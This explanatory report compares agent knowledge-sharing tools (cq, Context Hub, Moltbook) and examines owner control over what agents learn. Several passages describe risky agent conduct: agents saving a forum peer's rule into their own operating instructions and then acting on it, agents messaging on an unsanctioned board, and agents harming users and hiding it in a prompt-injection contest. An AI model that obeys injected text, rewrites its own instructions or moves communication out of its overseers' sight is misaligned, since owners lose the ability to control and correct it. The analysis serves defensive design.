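| Detail | Why it matters, up to 8,000 characters | The reply contains an error despite the success code |
| Action | What to do, up to 2,000 characters | Look for an error in the reply before treating it as a success |
| Tags | Subjects, plus optional languages, frameworks and type of problem | api, payments, error-handling |
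| Evidence | Confidence, number of confirmations, dates of first observation and last confirmation | 0.5 for a new unit |
| Status | Storage tier, flags and the ID of any replacement | Local, no flags |

Mozilla.ai gives no evidence that Stripe really behaves like this, so the lesson is best treated as an illustration.

### What the confidence score measures

A new unit starts with a confidence of 0.5. Each confirmation adds 0.1 and each flag subtracts 0.15, within limits of 0 and 1. The score affects which lessons an agent sees first. According to *cq*, an independent review of the code by the developers of another knowledge base, Commonplace, cq ranks results by relevance multiplied by confidence. The schema gives this formula for relevance:

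relevance = 0.55 × tag overlap + 0.15 × language match + 0.15 × framework match + 0.15 × pattern match

Tag overlap is the number of subject tags that the search and the unit share, divided by the number of different tags across both. The other three values are either 0 or 1. A search for "api", "payments" and "stripe" shares two of four tags with the Stripe unit, an overlap of 0.5. If the language is the only other match, relevance is 0.275 + 0.15 = 0.425. A new unit with exactly the right tags would have a relevance of 0.70.

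With five confirmations, the Stripe unit has a confidence of 1.0 and a ranking score of 0.425. The better-matched new unit scores 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.35, so it ranks second. This order makes sense if the confirmations are reliable.

However, a lesson with a confidence of 1.0 can still be wrong. The score reaches 1.0 after five confirmations, even if they all come from one company's agents running the same model. Wilson wanted three agents from three independent organisations to be able to outweigh 800 agents from two, but the schema has no standard field for the number of organisations. The sample unit in his proposal has a confidence of 0.94, which the current arithmetic can't produce because it only gives multiples of 0.05.

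The score also doesn't fall with age. Wilson proposed that confidence start to drop after 90 days without a new confirmation, but the schema has no such rule. If Stripe changed its interface after five agents had confirmed the lesson, the score would fall below 0.5 only after four flags.

### Tiers and human review

cq's *Architecture* page describes three tiers. Local units stay on one machine. An organisation's agents share units through a private store. The public tier, or Global Commons, is meant for advice that anyone's agent can use, with company details removed.

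A person must approve a unit before a private store shows it to other agents. Wilson acknowledges that this reviewer can judge only whether the lesson looks correct, safe and generally useful, because nobody can recreate the conditions in which the agent discovered it. The reviewer also has little evidence to check, because a unit doesn't identify the session it came from or include excerpts from it, according to the Commonplace developers.

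*AECP* (2026), a system for teams of coding agents, offers a stronger check. An agent can attach a small runnable test to a finding, and teammates can rerun it if they doubt the finding still holds. cq's units have no standard field for a test.

Review also protects the owner's secrets. A unit about a database fault might contain an access key or the address of an internal server. In *First Line of Defense for cq*, Mozilla.ai warns that people tend to approve automated suggestions too readily. It added a check that labels each unit from the end-of-session command as clean, a minor concern or a serious finding, and offers a cleaned-up version of the serious ones. The company admits that developers on a deadline may still approve units without checking them.

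The architecture page describes other safeguards, including filters for personal data and hidden instructions, verified identities for contributors, and protection against deliberate false entries, but some of them may not have been implemented. The Commonplace developers found that cq called neither a filtering program nor an identity system when agents proposed or searched for units. They examined only one version of the code, so Mozilla.ai may have added them since.

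### What cq exchange added

At first, owners who wanted to share units between machines had to run their own server. Later in 2026, Mozilla.ai launched *cq exchange*, which hosts the store for them. An owner signs in with a GitHub or Google account, gets a private area, and creates time-limited keys that let agents reach it from any machine.

The exchange also opened the Global Commons, which any agent can search for free. But Mozilla.ai supplies all of its units, and people outside the company can't yet add or nominate any. The *Introduction* to cq's documentation lists community nominations and private areas for organisations as plans.

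Agents with unrelated owners can therefore share a lesson only if their owners use the same server or Mozilla.ai publishes the lesson. For most owners, the public part of cq currently works more like a small reference library than a community. The planned version would be much closer to peer learning. In one of Wilson's examples, three companies separately discover that payment providers may send the same notification several times. A reviewer combines their lessons into one general unit, and each company keeps its original.

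### Context Hub and its feedback setting

Ng built Context Hub with Rohit Prsad over a weekend and released it in March 2026. An agent searches it for a service, fetches that service's current documentation for the programming language it is using, and writes its code. The documents are plain text files that anyone can read and propose changes to.

Ecosyste.ms' *Context Hub* page, which reproduces the project's own description, lists two ways for an agent to respond to a document. The agent can attach a note, for example that Stripe's payment notifications need a particular kind of check. The note stays on the owner's machine and appears automatically the next time the agent fetches that document. The agent can also rate the document up or down, with optional labels. The rating goes to the document's maintainers, who decide what to change.

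An agent's notes help only that agent, and other owners benefit only after a person has edited the document. When Ng announced Context Hub, he wrote that agents couldn't yet share discoveries with each other. A week later, in *Let's Help Agents Share Their Work* (2026), he said such sharing was in its early stages. He was inspired partly by Moltbook, though he found its conversations about souls only mildly entertaining and wanted something more practical.

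An owner can stop an agent from sending feedback by adding the line "feedback: false" to Context Hub's configuration file. The agent can still fetch documents. Feedback is on by default, so an owner who never looks at the settings may not realise that the agent is sending it.

### The Stripe lesson on cq and on Moltbook

Suppose an agent spends 20 minutes discovering the Stripe fault. It proposes a unit on cq, and a colleague of the agent's owner approves the unit. A month later, another agent at the same company starts work on payments, searches the store, and handles the error correctly the first time. It confirms the unit, whose confidence rises to 0.6. When Stripe starts sending 429, a third agent flags the unit as stale. Somebody writes a new unit, and the old unit's record points to the new one.

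On Moltbook, the first agent could post the lesson immediately, and any owner's agent could read it. But an agent that needs the lesson next month will have it only if it saw the post and saved it. If Stripe changes its interface, a reader might add a correction, but the author probably won't return to the thread, and other agents may miss a late comment if the thread is busy.

| | cq | Context Hub | Moltbook |
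|---|---|---|---|
| How an agent finds the lesson | Searches by subject | Fetches the service's documentation | Sees it in the feed or searches for it |
| Who checks it | A reviewer, then agents that use it | The document's maintainers | Any reader who chooses to |
| How a correction reaches readers | Through flags and a replacement unit | Through an edited document | Through a comment or another post |
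| How it is retired | A newer unit replaces it | Maintainers change or remove the text | The post drops out of the feed |

cq can also fail at the first step, since an agent that doesn't expect trouble may not search. *AECP* avoids this by recording which part of the code each finding applies to, then showing it automatically to any agent that opens that code.

Moltbook is better for explaining disagreements. An agent that flags a cq unit can write up to 1,000 characters about the problem, but the server never passes this explanation to agents that search. Those agents might learn that somebody considered the Stripe unit incorrect, but not why. A forum reply could say that the error occurs only in one version, and the author could ask which one, as Mira and Doug did when they worked out how to download a paper.

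Moltbook also covers every subject, while cq so far covers only coding. *SemaClaw* (2026), a paper on personal agents, suggests that owners in fields such as legal research might also pool what their agents learn. Advice in such fields is often harder to check than a reply from Stripe, so confirmations would probably be less reliable.

### Evidence of use and savings

Neither Mozilla.ai nor Ng has reported whether these tools raise agents' success rates, save tokens or prevent repeated errors. Wilson's proposal uses invented figures in one scenario, where the Stripe lesson saves an agent about 12,000 tokens and four minutes, and 847 agents in 312 organisations have confirmed it. The sample record dates the first observation of the fault to January 2025, over a year before work on cq began. Measuring real savings is part of the proposal's fourth and final phase.

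Public figures on usage are almost as scarce. cq had more than 1,100 stars on GitHub by the time cq exchange launched, and Context Hub had 10,636 by 20 March, but people can star a project without installing it. Context Hub's collection grew from under 100 documents to almost 1,000 in about a week, but this measures only how much material was available. The skills.sh page for *cq* recorded 12 installations by mid-May. The total is probably much higher, since owners can also install cq through Claude's plugin marketplace and several other channels.

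*Mozilla cq*, Heise's report on the launch, described the software as an early proof of concept and presented the benefit of shared confirmations as something Mozilla hoped for.

Spark, another shared memory for coding agents, may have better evidence. Wilson cites the paper about it, *Smarter Together* (Tablan, Taylor and colleagues, 2025), as reporting empirical results. He also says that Spark has no procedure for reviewing and promoting lessons, so its results wouldn't show whether cq's more elaborate process is worth the effort.

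The most useful figure would be how often a search returns a lesson that the agent needs and didn't already know. Every search uses tokens, even if it finds nothing. If a search used 500 tokens and a useful lesson saved Wilson's imagined 12,000, one search in 24 would have to succeed to save as many tokens as the searches used. A company whose agents keep using the same awkward internal service might easily reach that rate. An individual owner with a handful of private units probably wouldn't, unless the Global Commons covered the same tools.

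## Who decides what an agent learns, its peers or its owner?

An owner can overrule anything an agent has learned from a peer, because the lesson exists only in files that the owner can read and delete. But few owners check every note. Once an owner lets an agent visit forums and edit its own files, the agent usually decides what to keep, and peers supply much of what it chooses from. Unlike cq's private stores, Moltbook has no reviewer who must approve a tip before an agent can save it.

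### What the owner controls

Shapira and colleagues point out that an agent's owner has administrative control over the system that runs it and can change or revoke its permissions. An OpenClaw user can exercise this control in five main ways.

| What the owner can do | What this determines | What a peer can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the model | How easily a post can manipulate the agent | What the model reads on the forum |
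| Write the persona and operating instructions | Tone, priorities and limits | Later edits, if the agent may change these files |
| Grant access | Which sites, accounts and tools the agent can use | How the agent uses them |
| Require approval | Which commands and installations wait for consent | Anything that doesn't trigger a request |
| Read, correct or delete memory | What the agent remembers from then on | What it saves before the owner's next check |

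The choice of model matters most against deliberate attacks. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection*, a page about text that manipulates a model into unsafe actions, cites a 2026 contest with 272,000 attacks on agents in 41 scenarios. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack counted as a success only if the agent did something harmful and hid it from the user, so the contest can't show how readily agents adopt well-meant advice, which they have no reason to hide. According to the page, attackers who adapt to a defence have succeeded more than 80% of the time.

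Approvals can stop an agent from running a command it found in a post. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, a sandboxed agent can run a command on the owner's real machine only if the general policy, the list of allowed commands and any required approval all permit it. The owner can choose to be prompted before every command, only before unlisted ones, or never. If a command needs approval but OpenClaw can't show the owner a prompt, it blocks the command by default.

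These settings cover commands, so an agent may be able to edit a text file such as MEMORY.md without triggering them.

The owner can open and edit the persona and operating instructions from OpenClaw's settings menu. In Hermes Agent, another assistant program, an edit to either file takes effect only in the next session, according to Nous Research's *Which File Does What?*, so an owner who removes a bad rule also has to restart the session. The owner must also recognise that the rule is bad, which is hard if the agent saved it without its source.

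### A peer's advice within the owner's permissions

Suppose an owner lets an agent sort email, visit Moltbook and edit its own files. A peer on the forum recommends archiving any newsletter that stays unread for two weeks. The agent adds this rule to AGENTS.md, its file of operating instructions. A month later it archives a notice about a water shut-off, because the building manager sends notices through a newsletter service.

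The owner had already allowed every step, so no approval request appeared. The peer's advice changed how the agent used its access to the owner's email, though the peer never had that access itself. The owner will find the rule only by opening AGENTS.md or asking what happened to the notice.

Peers can influence other choices in the same way, such as which messages an agent treats as urgent, what it leaves out of a summary, or which skill it recommends. They can even affect decisions the owner makes personally. If an agent asks to install a skill and repeats a peer's reasons for wanting it, the owner may approve it because of a stranger's argument.

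An agent can also rewrite its persona. The agents in Shapira's study could change any file in their workspace, including their operating instructions. On Moltbook, agents' posts became less like their profiles during the first month, but posts alone can't show whether anyone had edited the persona files.

An agent blocked from Moltbook can still reach other agents. OpenClaw turns on messaging between agents by default, and if the list of permitted contacts is empty, every pair of agents can communicate. An owner who runs one agent for public forums and another for private email has to deliberately restrict messaging between them. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that agents under test had exchanged messages and files on an unsanctioned board.

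### Information or instruction?

Developers' guidance gives a peer no authority over an agent. Anthropic's January 2026 document on how it wants Claude to behave uses "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to: Anthropic, the operators who build products with Claude, and users. An agent that works for somebody else isn't a principal, so Claude doesn't have to follow its instructions. Claude should be courteous to such an agent if it is courteous too, and may treat it with suspicion if it acts with ill intent. Claude should treat instructions inside a web page, a search result or a tool's output as information.

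Whether one agent can decide what another learns depends on its role rather than on its being an AI. If one instance of Claude directs several others, it counts as their operator or user, and they should follow its instructions. It should treat their reports as information. Doug and Mira had the same owner, but neither worked under the other, so Mira did not have to follow Doug's advice.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) reaches much the same result by ranking instructions. The document's own fixed rules come first, then instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, and then defaults that context can override. Tool outputs and quoted text have no authority, so neither do forum posts, which reach an agent as tool output. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still described this chain of command as the core of the document.

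However, a user can give authority to other text. Someone who asks a coding agent to add a feature normally expects it to follow the instructions in the project's AGENTS.md file. In such cases, OpenAI wants the model to ignore instructions clearly unrelated to the task, follow low-risk ones that the user clearly intended, and ask about any that might be intended but could have serious side effects. Otherwise, the model should make its best guess and tell the user what it assumed.

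Moltbook makes this hard to apply, because an agent joins when its owner sends it a link and tells it to follow the instructions there. OpenClaw's security page lists almost the same request as a warning sign: "Read this file/URL and do exactly what it says." The owner presumably meant the agent to follow the site's directions for registering and visiting, but not every post. The agent has to make that distinction itself while following a site checklist that includes reading those posts.

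OpenAI's guidance considers the case where a page the user trusted has since changed. In its example, a user tells an agent to follow security instructions on a company wiki, and an attacker has added directions to turn off two-factor authentication. Under that guidance, the agent should stop and ask. A post about archiving old newsletters is far less alarming, so an agent could follow the guidance carefully and still see no reason to ask.

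### How saved advice gains authority

A post has no authority while an agent reads it as tool output, but its advice can gain authority once it is in a file that loads alongside the owner's instructions. In Hermes Agent, a saved memory becomes part of the system prompt from the next session. According to Anthropic, operators usually put their instructions in the system prompt, so a model has good reason to take text there seriously. The peer's advice then looks as if the owner wrote it, though the owner may never have seen it.

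Labels on the original text offer limited protection. OpenClaw puts markers around some kinds of outside content to show that it is untrusted, and labels its source as external, but an agent that rewrites a tip in its own words can easily leave out both the markers and the source label.

OpenAI's guidance partly addresses this by forbidding self-modification unless an applicable instruction explicitly authorises it. A change to an agent's standing instructions could reasonably count as self-modification. But OpenClaw's default instructions authorise updates to memory. An owner who keeps those defaults has agreed to let the agent write notes, which is different from agreeing to a rule about newsletters.

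Models also don't always follow the ranking. *IH-Benchmark and the Instruction Hierarchy Gap* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that models fall short of the ideal in which system instructions outrank the user's and the user's outrank tool outputs. It bases this on a benchmark that McCauley, Kan and Martin published on 28 July. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully match the Model Spec.

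A result Willison (2026) described in August suggests that an agent may trust its own notes too much. Researchers planted instructions in a model's reasoning trace, the text it produces while working out an answer, and fed the trace back to a model. The model was much more likely to follow instructions in the trace than instructions placed elsewhere. The researchers didn't test memory files, but an agent's saved notes also look like its own earlier thinking, so a false claim from a forum could be harder to correct once the agent has saved it.

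### Owners who learned by writing rules

In a month-long study published in March 2026, Chen and colleagues describe owners who learned about themselves by instructing their agents. At first, the owners wrote personas and rules and edited memory files. As the agents gained saved experience, the owners moved from directing them to observing them. The researchers call the relationship "bidirectional scaffolding" because owners support their agents' development and have to think harder about their own habits to do so.

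The main example is the discussion of "when to wake your human", which produced the rule about money, safety and irreversible steps. To write such a rule, an owner has to decide what counts as an emergency and what the agent can settle alone, which most people never spell out. Owners reported that spelling this out made them rethink their priorities and routines.

The researchers also describe owners and agents negotiating over what to keep in the memory file. Owners may learn from these negotiations, for example when an agent finds a better way to organise its notes.

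This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. It comes from one qualitative study by researchers who ran agents themselves, and they say they drew particularly on their own experience for the observations about owners. The paper gives no count of owners who reported a change and describes no interviews. Its other examples are social media posts by people using AI tools on their own, including an engineer who found that explaining his goals to an AI forced him to spell out design decisions. These posts support the idea that giving instructions can clarify a person's thinking, but none involved an agent forum.

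### Three readings of peer learning

Suppose an agent starts waking its owner only for emergencies, a week after other agents discussed when to wake an owner on Moltbook. The agent may have read the discussion and saved the rule, or its owner may have read it and changed the agent's instructions. Or the agent may have proposed the rule because its training had taught it to be careful with money and irreversible actions.

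| Reading | Evidence in favour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agents learn from one another | On a replica of Moltbook, agents saved claims from posts and later acted on them | Nobody has measured how often this happens on the real site |
| Owners learn through their agents and pass changes on | Owners told Chen's group that writing rules changed their priorities | No interviews or counts, and no record of which changes owners made |
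| Both mostly reflect shared training and software | OpenClaw's default files closely match the memory system that agents were said to have converged on | It can't explain solutions to one owner's particular problem |

The rule about waking owners may well fit the third reading. In October 2025, three months before Moltbook opened, the Model Spec already told models to avoid irreversible side effects, agree on spending limits, and ask before potentially costly actions. Many agents on the forum ran on other companies' models, but those companies probably train for similar caution. Researchers could test this by asking agents that have never visited a forum to say when they would wake their owners. If most of them give the same three exceptions, the forum discussion added little.

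People also initiated most of the agents' actions in the laboratory study, Shapira and colleagues report. Even when told to act autonomously, the agents rarely planned their own work and kept asking for detailed instructions. Faulty scheduling software was part of the cause, but the researchers didn't see more self-directed work after fixing it. Owners prompted an unknown share of the forum agents' posts, and if those agents behave like the ones in the laboratory, owners probably also initiate many of the changes in what the agents do.

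Agents bought and sold effectively nothing on the trading sites, which may be another sign that owners influence what agents learn. Chen's group concluded that all real value came from human demand, and the physician's podcast skill is consistent with that conclusion.

But sales are a poor measure of learning. Skills were free on ClawHub and in forum posts, so an agent had little reason to buy one, and many owners may never have given their agents money to spend. The paper also doesn't explain how the researchers measured sales. The trading sites show that agents had no working economy of their own, which fits all three readings.

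Shared software and training best explain the habits that most agents have in common. They don't explain as well why agents share an unusual skill or a workaround for one machine, since agents without the same problem would have no reason to invent it. Agents or owners must have passed these on, but the forum posts can't show which. A history of the workspace files would help if it recorded whether the agent or the owner made each edit. Conversations are weaker evidence of what an agent learned. Mira announced a new safety policy after talking to Doug, but the researchers never found it in Mira's files.

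### Free adoption or the owner's approval

The argument for letting agents adopt advice freely is that it saves owners time. An agent that finds a fix for a broken calendar sync at 3 a.m. can use it before the owner wakes up. Many owners also couldn't judge a technical fix, so requiring their approval would add delay but little protection.

Frequent requests can make an owner's approval worthless. OpenAI warns that users who are asked to confirm trivial actions may learn to confirm everything automatically. Moltbook now advises agents to visit every half hour. If each saved tip needed approval, an agent that saved one every ten visits would send its owner about five requests a day from the forum alone. Developers are also moving away from constant prompts in other work. Around August 2026, Willison noted that Anthropic had made Claude Code's auto mode the default on several plans. This mode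 lets the coding agent work with fewer interruptions.

When agents freely adopt what their peers recommend, owners have to live with mistakes they never saw being made. These can include false claims saved from posts, as Zhang and colleagues' experiment showed. Even good advice may not suit a particular owner. Only the owner knows which newsletters matter, and the peer who recommended the archiving rule loses nothing when it goes wrong.

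Even an owner who reviews every saved note can't stop a post from influencing the agent during the session in which it reads the post. Good tips may also spend days waiting for approval, or never get it because the owner is busy.

A simple calculation shows when review is worth the trouble. Let r be the time it takes to review a tip, p the chance that the tip is bad, c the chance that the owner notices, and h the time lost if a bad tip gets through. Ignoring delays to good tips, review saves time on average if:

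r < p × c × h

Suppose a review takes one minute, one tip in ten is bad, and the owner catches half of the bad ones. Review then saves time only if a bad tip would waste more than 20 minutes (1 / (0.1 × 0.5)). These numbers are invented, but by the same reasoning, owners should probably save their attention for changes that could do serious damage. A missed payment or a deleted folder would easily waste more than 20 minutes, whereas an awkward format for meeting notes wouldn't.

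A mixed arrangement is therefore probably best. An agent could freely save tips in a separate file of reference notes, each with its source and date, and use them for work that is easy to undo. It would need approval to change its persona or operating instructions, install a skill that contains scripts, or adopt a standing rule about spending, deleting or contacting people.

The software should enforce these limits, because agents don't reliably know when to ask. Shapira and colleagues judged that their agents could carry out well-defined subtasks but couldn't reliably recognise when to defer to their owner. An agent told to "ask me about anything important" would therefore tend to miss cases where it should ask.

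OpenClaw's developers also recommend having a separate reader agent, with no tools or only read-only ones, handle untrusted content and pass a summary to the main agent. On a forum, this would keep the agent with access to the owner's accounts from reading the original posts. A false claim could still end up in the summary, though, and might seem more trustworthy because it came from the owner's own reader agent. Sending the summary to the owner first would give them a chance to catch the claim, but they would have more to read.

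How well any of this works depends largely on the default settings. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats the limits of an agent's authority as a shared responsibility of model developers, deployers and users. It also lists memory management among the design choices that can contain or worsen security problems. An owner who never opens the settings leaves these choices to the developer. With OpenClaw, that owner gets an agent that updates its memory without asking, can message the owner's other agents, and runs outside a sandbox. If OpenClaw required approval by default for changes to SOUL.md and AGENTS.md but not MEMORY.md, the owner in the newsletter example would have seen the archiving rule before it took effect. An agent could still save the same rule in MEMORY.md, so OpenClaw would also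 have to make clear to the model that notes there are reference material and don't carry the owner's authority.
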